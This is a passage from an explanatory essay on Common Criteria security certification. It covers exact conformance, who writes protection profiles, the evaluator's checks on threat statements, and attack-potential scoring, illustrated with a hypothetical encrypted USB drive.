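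Lack of money also limited what the government wrote. In a news report reposted on SecLists in October 2004, a NIAP official said the agency wanted profiles for a range of environments but lacked the resources, and was concentrating on defence and intelligence. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the software company Symantec, told Washington Technology's *Could Common Criteria be better with vendor input?* (2007) that Defense Department customers regarded the scheme as a procurement hurdle, and that it might be more relevant if vendors helped to develop it. Shapiro told Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that he still thought the scheme itself was sound. In 2002 he had suggested another kind of author, a reputable group of computer scientists, who would need to publish both evaluation criteria and an effective set of requirements for a secure operating system. No such group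 appears among the CCRA's typical sponsors.

### Exact conformance and the technical communities

NIAP responded by taking choices away from vendors and laboratories. The most direct accounts of the change come from vendors' marketing pages. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* dates the start of the change to October 2009 and explains that vendors had been defining a narrow boundary, passing quickly, then advertising a high level without mentioning the boundary. Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* says NIAP stopped accepting level-based evaluations in 2013.

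Consistency between laboratories was the other reason. One interviewee told Ferreira and colleagues that officials had given up reviewing source code because it was risky for vendors, expensive for laboratories, and did not give officials the confidence they needed, as they "had no sense of consistency". Ferreira and colleagues found wording in the standard that leaves room for inconsistency, such as an instruction to determine that a design is an "accurate and complete" instantiation of the requirements. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about that, but they are less likely to disagree about whether a switch accepted a particular encryption method.

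The recognition arrangement made the US preference an international rule for collaborative profiles. A certificate that claims one of these profiles may include only the functional and assurance requirements that the profile and its supporting documents define. The existing types of conformance let vendors add other requirements, so CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021) defined a stricter type, exact conformance, to enforce the rule. The addenda first appeared in 2017, with NIAP as technical editor.

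To compare the three types, suppose a government turns the USB drive document from the worked example into a profile, including the assumption that host computers are free of malware. A vendor then submits a drive with its own keypad, which malware on the host cannot observe.

| Type | What the Security Target must contain | What the keypad vendor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The profile's threats, policies, assumptions and objectives unchanged, and its requirements with the blanks filled in | Certify the drive without credit for the keypad, unless the profile lists it as an option |
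| Strict | Everything in the profile, plus any further threats, policies and requirements the vendor wants to add | Claim the keypad, and drop the part of the assumption about malware recording the PIN |
| Demonstrable | A problem and a solution equivalent to the profile's, or more demanding, in the vendor's own terms | Do the same, or replace the PIN with a fingerprint reader and argue that it is at least as restrictive |

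Strict and demonstrable conformance both guard against delegation by letting the vendor add an assumption only if it does not weaken the profile's security problem. Under strict conformance, for example, a vendor could not add "owners choose unpredictable PINs", because that would help to counter the finder's guesses, which the profile expects the drive to counter itself. This rule does not restrict assumptions written into the profile itself, such as A.PEER.

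Exact conformance gives those authors the most control. They can even list which other profiles a vendor may claim alongside theirs. To keep this workable, CCDB also defined optional requirements, some of which vendors can freely choose to meet, while others become compulsory if the product has a particular feature. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, a template for authors, includes a section for listing such features. A vendor whose product has a listed feature cannot leave it out of the evaluation. A vendor with an unlisted feature is in the same position as the maker of the tamper-resistant switch.

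Because so much depends on who writes a profile, NIAP now shares the work. Its *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) invites government agencies and companies to join technical communities that develop and maintain the profiles, roughly as Higaki had asked. NIST and NSA had earlier justified government-led profiles as a way to produce a consistent set for key technologies and build consensus with the public and private sectors. An international community extends that consensus across borders. Competing vendors can spot a requirement that favours one of them, laboratories know what they can test, and the certificates carry more weight abroad. But writing profiles this way takes longer, as the late conversions to CC:2022 showed, and the requirements tend to suit the average product. Patel notices this in the prescribed tests, which authors write for a whole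 category and therefore "bend toward what every product can do".

Some laboratories disliked the change from the start. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a writer with 30 years in IT security complained that some governments seemed to want profiles specific enough to program their evaluators, and argued that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all". atsec sells its evaluators' judgement, so it has an interest in saying this, but an evaluator who runs only the listed tests is unlikely to find a weakness that the profile's writers missed.

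The standard still includes both approaches. atsec (2023) describes one as specification-based, with exact conformance, and the other as attack-based, with strict or demonstrable conformance and usually an assurance level.

### An industry profile: the smart-card chip

Eurosmart, the European association of the digital security industry, issues the main profile for smart card chips. Germany's BSI certified the first version in 2014, and Eurosmart (2026) announced on 13 March 2026 that BSI had certified the second, which follows CC:2022. The chipmakers Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics sponsored the second version together with Thales, a French technology company, so the firms whose products will face the requirements paid for writing them.

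On the central question of physical access, Eurosmart's profile is stricter than NSA's profile for operating systems. It describes a tamper-resistant chip, so the chip must withstand someone holding it. NSA assumed that nobody could get physical access to the computer, and the international community for network devices made much the same assumption. Eurosmart also published optional modules under which laboratories examine some functions, such as secure data loading, at a higher assurance level than the rest.

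The sponsors had good reasons to be strict. A bank or passport office gives the chip to strangers, so it is unlikely to buy one whose certificate assumes the chip stays in a locked room. Established makers can already meet demanding requirements, and a high minimum probably keeps cheaper rivals out. Neither motive would have led to strict requirements for a desktop operating system in 2002, when buyers insisted on a certificate but accepted assumptions that their own offices did not meet.

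The sponsors' interests are easier to see in what the profile excludes or makes optional. The target of evaluation may include dedicated software only if the chip's manufacturer supplies it, so an application that another company loads onto the card is outside. Cryptographic services and the authentication of the chip to outside systems are among five optional packages, so two chips with the same profile on their certificates can differ in what a laboratory has checked. A single profile can't show that industry authors are generally strict, but this one suggests considering who loses money when the threat statement is wrong, as well as who wrote it.

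### How long a profile stays current

Profiles last from a few years to more than a decade. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* gives issue and retirement dates for those no longer in use:

- The US profile for anti-virus software on workstations lasted from July 2007 to January 2011.
- A South Korean firewall profile lasted from April 2008 to June 2019.
- A profile for role-based access control, in which permissions depend on a person's job, lasted from July 1998 to September 2011.

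The first version of the chip profile was in use for twelve years. Eurosmart is already preparing a third version to incorporate the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The network device community revises much more often. According to the history in Common Criteria (2020), it released version 2.0 in May 2017, 2.1 in September 2018, 2.2 in December 2019 and another update three months later.

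The difference comes partly from the content. The basic threat to the chip, an attacker who has it and time to work on it, has changed little since 2014. A network device profile names protocols and algorithms, which go out of date as researchers break them or standards bodies replace them.

Assumptions can also go out of date without an author noticing, because no test fails when they do. The operating-system profile restated requirements that were almost 14 years old when NSA published it, almost 17 when Microsoft used it for Windows 2000, and 20 when Microsoft used it for Windows XP. In 2005 it still made sense to require individual logins, file permissions and audit logs, but few office computers communicated only with machines under the same management, as A.PEER assumed.

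## What the evaluator checks in the threat statement

The evaluator judges whether a threat statement is clear, whether it has the required form and whether the rest of the document addresses it, but does not have to judge whether the author has listed every threat that matters. Some rules let an evaluator or a certification body question the list, but most of these rules depend on what the author chose to write down.

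The instructions come from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' handbook for CC:2022. Work units with codes beginning APE apply to Protection Profiles, and those beginning ASE apply to Security Targets. APE_SPD.1-1 to 1-4 cover a profile's threats, policies and assumptions, and APE_OBJ.2-4 to 2-6 cover the objectives that address them. The matching units for a Security Target are under ASE_SPD.1 and ASE_OBJ.2.

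| Work unit | What the evaluator must establish | What the author may omit or keep short |
|---|---|---|
| APE_SPD.1-1 | The document describes the threats | All threats, if every objective comes from policies or assumptions |
| APE_SPD.1-2 | Each threat has an agent, an asset and an adverse action | The agent's expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation |
| APE_SPD.1-3 | Each policy is a rule or guideline, and is clear enough to trace objectives to | All policies, if every objective comes from threats or assumptions |
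| APE_SPD.1-4 | Buyers can tell from each assumption whether their environment matches it | All assumptions |
| APE_OBJ.2-4 | The objectives for each threat are enough to counter it, and each one contributes | "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y" |
| APE_OBJ.2-5 | The objectives for each policy are enough to enforce it, and each one contributes | "Security Objective X directly enforces OSP Y" |
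| APE_OBJ.2-6 | The environment's objectives for each assumption are enough to uphold it, and each one contributes | "Security Objective X directly upholds Assumption Y" |

### Checking the list itself

Under APE_SPD.1, the evaluator determines whether the author has clearly defined the security problem. The Board prescribes only the protection profile as evidence. Incident reports, published attacks on similar products or notes from the author's threat analysis would help an evaluator find a missing threat, but the evaluator can reach a verdict without them.

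A profile can pass without listing any threats if all its objectives come from policies and assumptions, because the evaluator then treats APE_SPD.1-1 and 1-2 as satisfied. NSA's operating-system profile, which Microsoft used for Windows 2000, would qualify because NSA derived its objectives from three policies. The rule is reasonable for a product that exists to enforce a regulation, but it also lets an author leave out threats that are awkward to describe.

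If the document lists threats, the evaluator checks that each one includes an agent, an asset and an action. "Malware is a growing danger" would fail because it has no asset and no action. T.FINDER, the threat in the USB drive example, would pass because it describes a person who finds the drive and reads the files on it. It would pass even without the details about the finder's equipment and motives. The Board says only that authors may describe an agent's expertise or resources, so the network device profile's bare term "threat agents" is enough.

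APE_SPD.1-4 helps buyers more than any other unit. It requires an author to explain each assumption in enough detail for consumers to compare it with their own environment because, according to the Board, a buyer who misunderstands an assumption may use the product where it is not secure. But a clearly explained assumption can still fit almost no buyer's environment. One example is A.PEER, the NSA assumption that every connected system is under the same management. This unit gave the evaluator no reason to object to A.PEER, and its clear wording protected only buyers who read the document.

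### Checking that the objectives answer the list

Evaluating the objectives takes more judgment. Under APE_OBJ.2-4, a threat with no objective tracing to it is an automatic fail. For every other threat, the evaluator must determine that the objectives, if achieved, would remove the threat, sufficiently diminish it or sufficiently mitigate its effects, which takes some knowledge of security. If O.PIN for the USB drive allowed 10,000 guesses instead of ten, an evaluator could reasonably reject it as insufficient. The Board sets no threshold, so another evaluator could accept it.

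Every objective traced to a threat must also help counter it. If the author traced the objective "the drive records logins" to T.FINDER, the evaluator should object, because a record stored on a lost drive does nothing to stop the finder.

The Board does not accept a table of links alone as a justification, so the author has to add an explanation. For an objective that merely states the intent to prevent a threat, a seven-word explanation is enough. The Board meant this for easy cases, but an author can make a hard case look easy by wording the objective and the threat alike.

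The same short form can be used for assumptions, even when the objective only restates the assumption. In the USB document, OE.HOST does little more than restate A.CLEAN_HOST, the assumption that host computers are free of malware. The evaluator confirms that if the owner's organisation achieves OE.HOST, the assumption holds. The same would be true of any assumption paired with its own restatement, however far-fetched. The evaluator does not check whether any organisation could achieve the objective.

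A protection profile that uses direct rationale has no objectives for the product, so the evaluator applies nearly the same test to its functional requirements. Under APE_REQ.1-11, a bare list of requirements is not enough, but "SFR X directly counters Threat Y" can be enough in simple cases. The network device profile's entry for T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE is close to that minimum.

One check can expose a missing threat. Under APE_OBJ.2-2, each objective for the product must trace to at least one threat or policy. If one does not, the Board concludes that the rationale is incomplete, the problem definition is incomplete or the objective has no useful purpose. Suppose the USB document limited T.FINDER to a finder who guesses PINs and dropped the policy on encryption. The evaluator would have to object because O.ENCRYPT would trace to nothing, since encryption does not stop someone who guesses the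 PIN.

The author can repair the document by adding a threat in which the finder opens the case and reads the memory chip. Deleting O.ENCRYPT would also satisfy the unit, but buyers would then get a certified drive that need not encrypt anything. If the author had never thought of the memory chip, the document would not have included O.ENCRYPT, and the evaluator would have had nothing to notice. The check finds an omitted threat only when the document still contains the defence against it.

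### The clauses behind these limits

The work units follow from two clauses in the first part of the standard. In clause 7.1.1, CCRA calls the security problem definition "axiomatic" and adds that the process of deriving it "falls outside the scope of the CC". The evaluator takes the problem as given, like an axiom in a proof, and asks whether the objectives solve it and whether the product meets the requirements.

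The clause could also be read as excluding only the process of deriving the list, though this narrower reading makes little difference in practice. It would let an evaluator judge the list itself, so a laboratory could fail the USB document for omitting malware on the host computer, however the list was derived. But none of the four units on the problem definition requires the evaluator to do this.

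Under clause 7.1.4, evaluators treat assumptions as true, and "they are not tested in any way". This is why authors may not assume anything about the product itself, but the clause does not protect buyers whose environment is less safe than the one the vendor assumed.

Both clauses appear to have survived in the 2026 edition. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), the public draft of the new Part 1, lists changes to terminology, conformance to packages and modular profiles, as well as corrections of errors. It also repeats the 2022 statement that meeting all the requirements solves the problem "as defined". The final draft, on which ISO/IEC (2025) opened voting in December 2025, has a similar list of changes and keeps the general clause on the problem definition and the clause on assumptions under their old numbers. In May 2026 ISO/IEC (2026) published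 the new methodology, which still contains APE_SPD.1 and ASE_SPD.1. According to a forum reply in *Documentation for ISO15408:2022*, an updated ISO guide, TR 22216, will list all the changes. For now, evaluators working under the recognition arrangement use the 2022 text.

### Rules that point the other way

Right after the sentence on untested assumptions, CCRA notes that evaluating the document nevertheless helps to "detect unrealistic assumptions" for the type of product and environment, and that these "can become unacceptable". This is the best textual evidence that evaluators do more than check form, but it probably describes a side effect. To decide whether buyers will understand an assumption, an evaluator must think about what it would mean in practice, and will often notice if it is absurd. The evaluator can then raise it with the vendor or the certification body. But CCRA does not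 say who decides that an assumption has become unacceptable, and the two units in the table that cover assumptions test clarity and logic. Neither lets the evaluator give a fail verdict because an assumption is unrealistic.

The 2024 ISO/IEC draft has a firmer rule linking the threats to the depth of the evaluation. Under this rule, the assurance requirements must be "in line with" the security expectations that follow from the problem definition. The evaluator can catch a mismatch, such as a very capable attacker paired with little vulnerability analysis, by comparing these two parts of the document being evaluated.

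The rule is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, under APE_REQ.1-13, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board reminds evaluators that any explanation for the choice of assurance requirements is correct if it is coherent and has no obvious inconsistency with the rest of the profile. Second, authors don't have to describe the attacker's abilities, so the rule burdens candid authors more than vague ones. If the USB drive profile describes the finder as a specialist with a laboratory, the vendor will need deeper and more expensive testing to stay consistent. If it mentions only "a person who finds the drive", there is no stated ability for the testing to be inconsistent with.

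The ban on misleading product types also gives an evaluator an indirect way to challenge the threat statement. In CCRA's example of a "firewall" that assumes only benign users, the evaluator can object that buyers expect a firewall to withstand hostile traffic. That is a judgement about whether the problem suits the product, but the objection is to the label, so the vendor could answer it by choosing a more modest name for the product and keeping the assumption.

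The evaluator has the most power over the threat list when a Security Target claims conformance to a profile, because the profile provides another list to compare it with. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) makes clear that such a Security Target must contain a rationale for the claim, covering the product type, the security problem definition, the objectives and the requirements. The overview of Security Targets in CC:2022 had left this rationale out, and the correction is mandatory. If a vendor that claims exact conformance drops one of the profile's threats, the evaluator can point to the missing entry.

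This comparison can establish completeness only relative to the profile. An evaluator examining the profile itself goes back to APE_SPD.1-1 to 1-4 and has no further list to compare it with. Whether the profile lists the right threats therefore depends on who wrote it.

The last safeguard is the certification body, which can decline to certify. ISO/IEC leaves the administrative and legal framework to the national or regional schemes, so this power comes from their rules. ISO/IEC does advise the authorities that run schemes to carefully check the products, properties and methods so that evaluations give meaningful results. A certifier could cite this advice against a Security Target that claims almost nothing. In the US scheme, exact conformance removes the argument about the vendor's list of threats.

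Published examples of a product being refused certification over a missing threat are hard to find, partly because the laboratory's report stays confidential and the public sees the Security Target only after certification. The nearest evidence is the revision history that Patel found, in which a vendor expanded its evaluation boundary after a certifier's comments. Expanding the boundary can bring more functions under examination, but it does not show that anyone compared the threats with what attackers were doing.

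### Testing the standard's own argument

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, asked whether conformance to the standard justifies the confidence that people place in it. Their method treats a standard as an argument and then looks for holes in it, in three steps:

1. The analyst writes down the claim that users want a certificate to support. For the Common Criteria, Graydon and Kelly chose the claim that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets. The analyst then draws a diagram that links this claim to smaller claims, and those to the evidence that the standard demands. The diagram keeps the standard's own wording, including its gaps and vague terms.
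2. The analyst criticises the diagram, looking for ambiguity, hidden assumptions, known fallacies and useful evidence that the standard fails to require. Missing evidence counts as a defect unless it would cost grossly more than the added confidence is worth.
3. The analyst returns to the standard and discards any problem that came from drawing the diagram badly.

Graydon, who did the analysis, found 173 issues and discarded 52, or 30%. Of the remaining 121, 60 were cases of missing or inadequate evidence, 28 were misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were other problems, mainly vague language. In one example, vendors at EAL4 and above must supply source code detailed enough to generate the product. Showing that someone could build the product from this code does not show that the vendor did, and if the vendor used different code, the buyer learns nothing about the product from the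 laboratory's review.

Graydon and Kelly observed that the standard aims for a clearly defined security problem but never requires the evaluator to analyse whether it is clear. Readers who interpret the problem differently may then have misplaced confidence in the solution. They also criticised the rationale for the assurance requirements, because its presence in an evaluated document suggests that somebody has judged the depth of testing appropriate, even though the explanation need not be compelling.

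The study is limited because one researcher, without particular expertise in software security, did the work over several weeks using the 2009 text. He left out the requirements for evaluating profiles. He also left out the methodology, on the ground that a standard should be clear without it. Leaving out the methodology weakens his finding on clarity, because the methodology requires evaluators to check that policies are understandable and assumptions sufficiently detailed. The criticism is stronger for threats, where the methodology requires only the agent, asset and action. The finding on assurance requirements still applies, because the 2022 methodology accepts any coherent explanation.

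The count of 121 issues is also hard to interpret, because Graydon and Kelly had no objective measure of how serious an issue is and accepted that experienced evaluators might apply the standard correctly despite its flaws. They started from a broader claim than the one in the CCRA, which is only that the evaluated product and its environment solve the problem as the document defines it. Some of the gap between the evidence and their claim therefore comes from users expecting more than the CCRA claims. They chose the broader claim deliberately, because their method tests a standard as people use it, and buyers do use certificates as evidence about risk.

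None of the 15 issues that Graydon and Kelly describe in detail is a missing threat. Their example of a safety argument shows how easy such a gap is to miss. The argument goes through the hazards in a log and is meant to show that a robot carrying parts around a factory is safe, but it would look just as sound if the log omitted a hazard.

Graydon and Kelly suggest that the standard may lack a clarity check because its writers didn't want to require a subjective judgement that could vary between reviewers. The same explanation may apply to completeness. Elsewhere, the methodology requires evaluators to determine that any new assurance requirement an author invents avoids the need for subjective judgement. Whether a threat list is complete is highly subjective, and two laboratories would probably give different answers. Graydon and Kelly's reply on clarity was that "imperfect evidence is more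 convincing than no evidence". That reply also works for completeness, as long as buyers can see that the verdict is one reviewer's opinion. A plain "pass" could worsen the false impression that Graydon and Kelly complained about.

### Three meanings of completeness

A "complete" threat statement may mean one in which every listed threat has an answer. CCRA uses the word this way when it calls a security problem definition "completely covered", which requires only that at least one objective traces to each entry. The evaluator checks this thoroughly, and also checks that the answers are adequate. For the USB drive, a pass means that O.PIN and O.ENCRYPT would deal with the finder described in T.FINDER.

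They may instead mean that the list suits the type of product. Someone who knows encrypted USB drives would expect to see theft, PIN guessing, an attack on the memory chip and malware on the host computer, and would ask why if any were missing. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security means something like this when it writes that an evaluation against a Protection Profile addresses "the known security threats". The evaluator can confirm that a Security Target matches the profile, but whether the profile's list suits the product type depends on what the profile's writers knew and when they last revised it. If a vendor writes its own list without a profile, the evaluator can use the ban on misleading product types and the note on unrealistic assumptions, but has no list to compare it with.

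The most demanding meaning is that the list covers what attackers do to the product once customers have it. This can change after the author has finished, and it differs between customers. Suppose thieves start to infect the computers in hotel business centres and collect the PINs that travellers type. The USB document still addresses every threat on its list. It might even match a profile for such drives, if that profile also includes the assumption that host computers are clean. But a customer whose staff work in hotels would lose files to an attack that the document excludes. No work unit on the threat statement checks for this gap, and penetration testing later in the evaluation relies on the same assumptions.

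To judge completeness in this sense, someone needs evidence from outside the document, such as theft records and customer reports. A buyer can do part of this by comparing the published assumptions with its own offices and travel habits, and APE_SPD.1-4 exists to make that comparison possible. But even careful reading won't show the buyer a threat that the author neither listed nor excluded by an assumption.

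## Testing the product against the stated attacker

After accepting the Security Target, the laboratory tries to break the product. The standard calls this vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). The evaluator looks for possible weaknesses, works out which ones an attacker could use, and tests those on the product. The threat statement limits the search, because the evaluator only has to rule out attacks by someone of a stated strength, in an environment where every assumption is true.

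The author of the Security Target sets that strength, called the attack potential, by choosing one of five levels of AVA_VAN or taking the level from a Protection Profile. In Common Criteria (2022), the part of the standard that defines the EALs, each EAL includes one of these levels:

| Level | EALs that include it | What the evaluator searches | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
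| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | Public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Public sources and design documents | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | The same, plus a selection of the source code | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | All the evidence, by a method fixed in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6, EAL7 | The same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

### What changes from level to level

At every level the evaluator installs the product by following the vendor's guide, then searches public sources, such as security mailing lists, for weaknesses reported in the product or in similar ones. The evaluator writes and runs a test for each plausible candidate, documenting it in enough detail for someone else to repeat. Evaluators may also improvise tests if they record them. At AVA_VAN.1, candidates come only from this public search and from anything the evaluator happens to notice during the rest of the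 evaluation.

From AVA_VAN.2 the evaluator also reads the vendor's design documents and thinks up ways in which the product might fail. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board lists five general kinds of weakness to consider, and the encrypted USB drive could have all of them:

- **Bypassing:** a finder reads the memory chip and never needs the PIN.
- **Tampering:** a finder alters the counter that locks the drive after ten wrong tries.
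- **Direct attack:** a finder guesses the PIN, perhaps because the drive's random number generator produces some PINs more often than others.
- **Monitoring:** a finder measures the drive's power use while it checks a PIN and infers the digits.
- **Misuse:** the manual leaves out a step, and the owner never switches encryption on.

At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator also follows up "areas of concern", such as an interface so complicated that mistakes are likely, even if nobody knows of an attack on it. The search of public sources expands to include conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.4 the evaluator has to describe the search method beforehand, should agree on it with the certification body, and may no longer just sample the evidence. AVA_VAN.5 is almost the same, but the evaluator plays a stronger attacker.

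### Scoring an attack

To decide whether an attack lies within the stated strength, the evaluator adds up points for five factors. A higher total means a more difficult attack. The Board provides this scale:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
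| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Restricted knowledge is what a vendor shares under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few people at the vendor have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product or how many samples the attack uses up.

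The total determines the verdict:

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels at which the product fails if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

The Board concedes that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. An evaluator may also pick a value between two entries. The scale has no row for motive, so the score is the same whether the finder in T.FINDER is curious or wants to sell the files. This omission matters because the Board expects a highly motivated attacker to acquire the necessary skills and equipment.

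The scale has no row for luck either. Anyone with an ordinary computer can make ten guesses at the drive's PIN within minutes, which scores 0 points. The guesses succeed on only 1 drive in 100,000, but by the table alone the lock would still fail at every level. The Board therefore lets the evaluator cite a low chance of success as a reason to depart from the table. The evaluator decides whether 1 in 100,000 is low enough.

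### Guessing the PIN after defeating the lock

Suppose the USB drive stores its count of wrong tries in a separate memory chip. The evaluator opens the case and finds that attaching a wire to one pin of that chip stops the drive from updating the count. The drive then never locks, so a program can keep trying PINs at five a second. Trying all 1,000,000 takes about 56 hours, and finding the right one takes half that time on average.

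The evaluator doesn't have to run the whole search. They can show that the drive still accepts guesses after, say, a hundred wrong ones, and calculate how long the full search would take. But they should measure the guessing speed themselves, because the Board wants independent confirmation of any speed the vendor gives.

The score could look like this:

- **Elapsed time, 4 points.** Discovering the trick took three weeks, and the guessing adds a little over two days, so the total is less than a month.
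- **Expertise, 6 points.** The attack needs an expert in hardware.
- **Knowledge, 0 points.** Everything the attacker needs to know is public.
- **Window of opportunity, 0 points.** The finder can keep the drive indefinitely, and shops sell identical drives to practise on.
- **Equipment, 4 points.** The attacker needs probes and a chip reader, which count as specialised.

The total is 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14, which is Moderate. The drive passes at EAL4 and fails at EAL5. But another evaluator might decide that a proficient hobbyist could do the work, which is worth 3 points for expertise instead of 6. The total would then be 11, and the drive would fail at EAL4 too. A vendor seeking an EAL4 certificate therefore has good reason to argue that the attack requires an expert.

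The score can also fall after the evaluation, even if the drive has not changed. If somebody publishes the method and sells a cheap clip that fits the chip, the finder needs only the 56 hours, with no skill or special equipment. That scores 1 point, and a drive with that score fails at every level. The Board notes that freely distributed tools can replace expertise.

The vendor could slow the attack by making the drive take ten seconds to check each PIN. The average search would then last about 58 days. Adding the three weeks of research brings the elapsed time to between two and three months, which earns 10 points and raises the total to 20, so the drive would pass at EAL5. If the evaluator counts the full search of 116 days instead, elapsed time earns 15 points, the total is 25, and the drive passes at every level. The Board's guidance doesn't settle which figure to use, because the Board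 tells evaluators to assume the worst case for elapsed time but uses the average in its own example of guessing a PIN at a computer terminal.

Filling the case with resin might work even better. The finder has only one drive with the owner's files on it, so if opening the case usually destroys the drive, the evaluator rates the window of opportunity "none" and treats the attack as impossible.

### Malware on the host computer

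A thief could also infect a computer in a hotel business centre with a program that copies the drive's files once a guest unlocks it. A proficient programmer could write the program within a week (3 + 1 points) using public information and an ordinary computer (0 + 0). The guest only has to plug the drive in for a few minutes, which counts as easy access (1 point). The total is 5, so this attack is much easier than tampering with the counter, and the drive would fail even at AVA_VAN.1.

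The evaluator never calculates that total, because the Security Target includes the assumption that the host computer is free of malware (A.CLEAN_HOST). The evaluator notes malware as a possible weakness, records that it does not apply in the stated environment, and leaves it out of the tests. The Board also tells evaluators to make the test set-up satisfy the relevant objectives for the environment, so the laboratory plugs the drive into a clean computer.

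| Attack on the USB drive | Points | EAL2 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked counter, expert needed | 14 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Blocked counter, proficient person is enough | 11 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Blocked counter, ten seconds per PIN (average search) | 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Blocked counter, clip on sale | 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Malware, with A.CLEAN_HOST | None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
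| Malware, without A.CLEAN_HOST | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Even if a vendor paid for an EAL6 evaluation, in which the evaluator studies all the source code and acts as an attacker of High potential, the laboratory would not test the drive on an infected computer. The evaluation would cover that attack only if the assumption that the computer is free of malware were changed.

Leaving out such attacks is reasonable where the assumption is true. The Board gives the example of a product that only authorised people can reach, which makes weaknesses to physical tampering irrelevant. The network device profile assumes that nobody attacks the device physically, so an evaluator who finds that opening a switch exposes its keys can disregard the finding. This does the buyer no harm as long as the switch is in a locked room.

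### Weaknesses beyond the stated attacker

A residual vulnerability is a real weakness that only an attacker stronger than the chosen level covers could exploit. The blocked counter, at 14 points, is one in an EAL4 evaluation. The evaluator must describe it in the evaluation technical report, with its source, the requirement it would violate and its score on each of the five factors. The drive still passes, even if the vendor doesn't fix the problem.

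Customers never see that report, so they cannot learn from it that an expert could read a lost drive in less than a month. Even the laboratory's list is probably incomplete, since evaluators do not have to search for weaknesses above the chosen level and report only those they come across. The Board also warns that one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so several residual vulnerabilities that are each difficult to use alone may together warrant a lower rating.

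### Capable attackers and shallow analysis

An author can describe a strong attacker and then choose a level that doesn't require the evaluator to test everything that attacker could do. Suppose the author rewrites T.FINDER as a hardware expert with specialised equipment but keeps AVA_VAN.2. Expertise and equipment alone add up to 10 points, which is already Enhanced-Basic, so the evaluator does not have to test any attack that needs both. The Security Target would then name an attacker whose most dangerous methods might not have been tested.

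The general model warns of this mismatch, and the Board uses it as its example of an obvious inconsistency in a Security Target. The safeguard against it is light, though, because the evaluator only has to "check" the explanation for the assurance requirements, and the Board defines that verb as a simple comparison that requires no expertise.

US evaluations against Protection Profiles follow this rule, but their testing is much shallower than the likely attackers warrant. For routers, switches and firewalls, ND iTC's *ND Supporting Document 4.0* (2025), which contains the test instructions for the network device profile, prescribes AVA_VAN.1. That is the level in EAL1, a package that Common Criteria recommends where "the threats to security are not viewed as serious". Yet US agencies buy these devices for national security systems, and Patel points out that products seeking certification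 attract exactly the attackers whom the Basic rating leaves out. The evaluations still follow the rule because the profile doesn't state its attackers' abilities, which leaves evaluators no basis for calling the testing too shallow.

A vendor cannot close the gap within the evaluation, because exact conformance prohibits extra assurance requirements. A switch maker that wants the equivalent of AVA_VAN.3 has to buy that testing separately, and the certificate will not reflect it. Patel recommends buying it when the real threat exceeds the Basic level.

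The US scheme has instead made the shallow search more consistent. ND iTC sorts the weaknesses evaluators should consider by source: public vulnerability reports, the technical community behind the profile, the evaluation team's own ideas, and the output of tools. NIAP also prescribes search terms. According to *Crucial updates to vulnerability mitigation*, a summary for vendors by the testing company atsec, these include the product's name, any enabled network-facing application interfaces, and terms the technical community has put in the profile. For each vulnerability found, NIAP expects either a reason it does not affect the product or a detailed explanation of the problem and any mitigation.

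### What the testing catches

Patel concludes that this kind of survey reliably finds simple flaws and known vulnerabilities inherited from a product's components, provided that the vendor supplies an honest list of those components. The list matters because the evaluator searches by name. If nobody tells the laboratory that a switch contains an old encryption library with published flaws, the evaluator has no reason to look it up. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the Board expects the vendor to list third-party components. AVA_VAN.1 has no such requirement, so the evaluations that depend most on public searches get a list only if the profile or the scheme requires one, or the vendor volunteers it.

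Catching known flaws is useful because many attackers rely on them, and a vendor may not have noticed that a component is out of date. Patel notes that vulnerability analysis is the part of the evaluation furthest from his own laboratory work, but his account of its limits matches the text of the methodology.

Patel writes that "there is no work unit for finding an unknown flaw", and it is hard to see how anyone could write one. To test whether a switch rejects a weak encryption method, an evaluator offers the method and watches the reply. The author of that test knew in advance what to offer and which reply would be wrong, but nobody knows either of these things about an undiscovered flaw. The methodology can guide the evaluator on where to look, which kinds of weakness to consider and how strong an attacker to imitate, but the evaluator still has to think of what the flaw might be.

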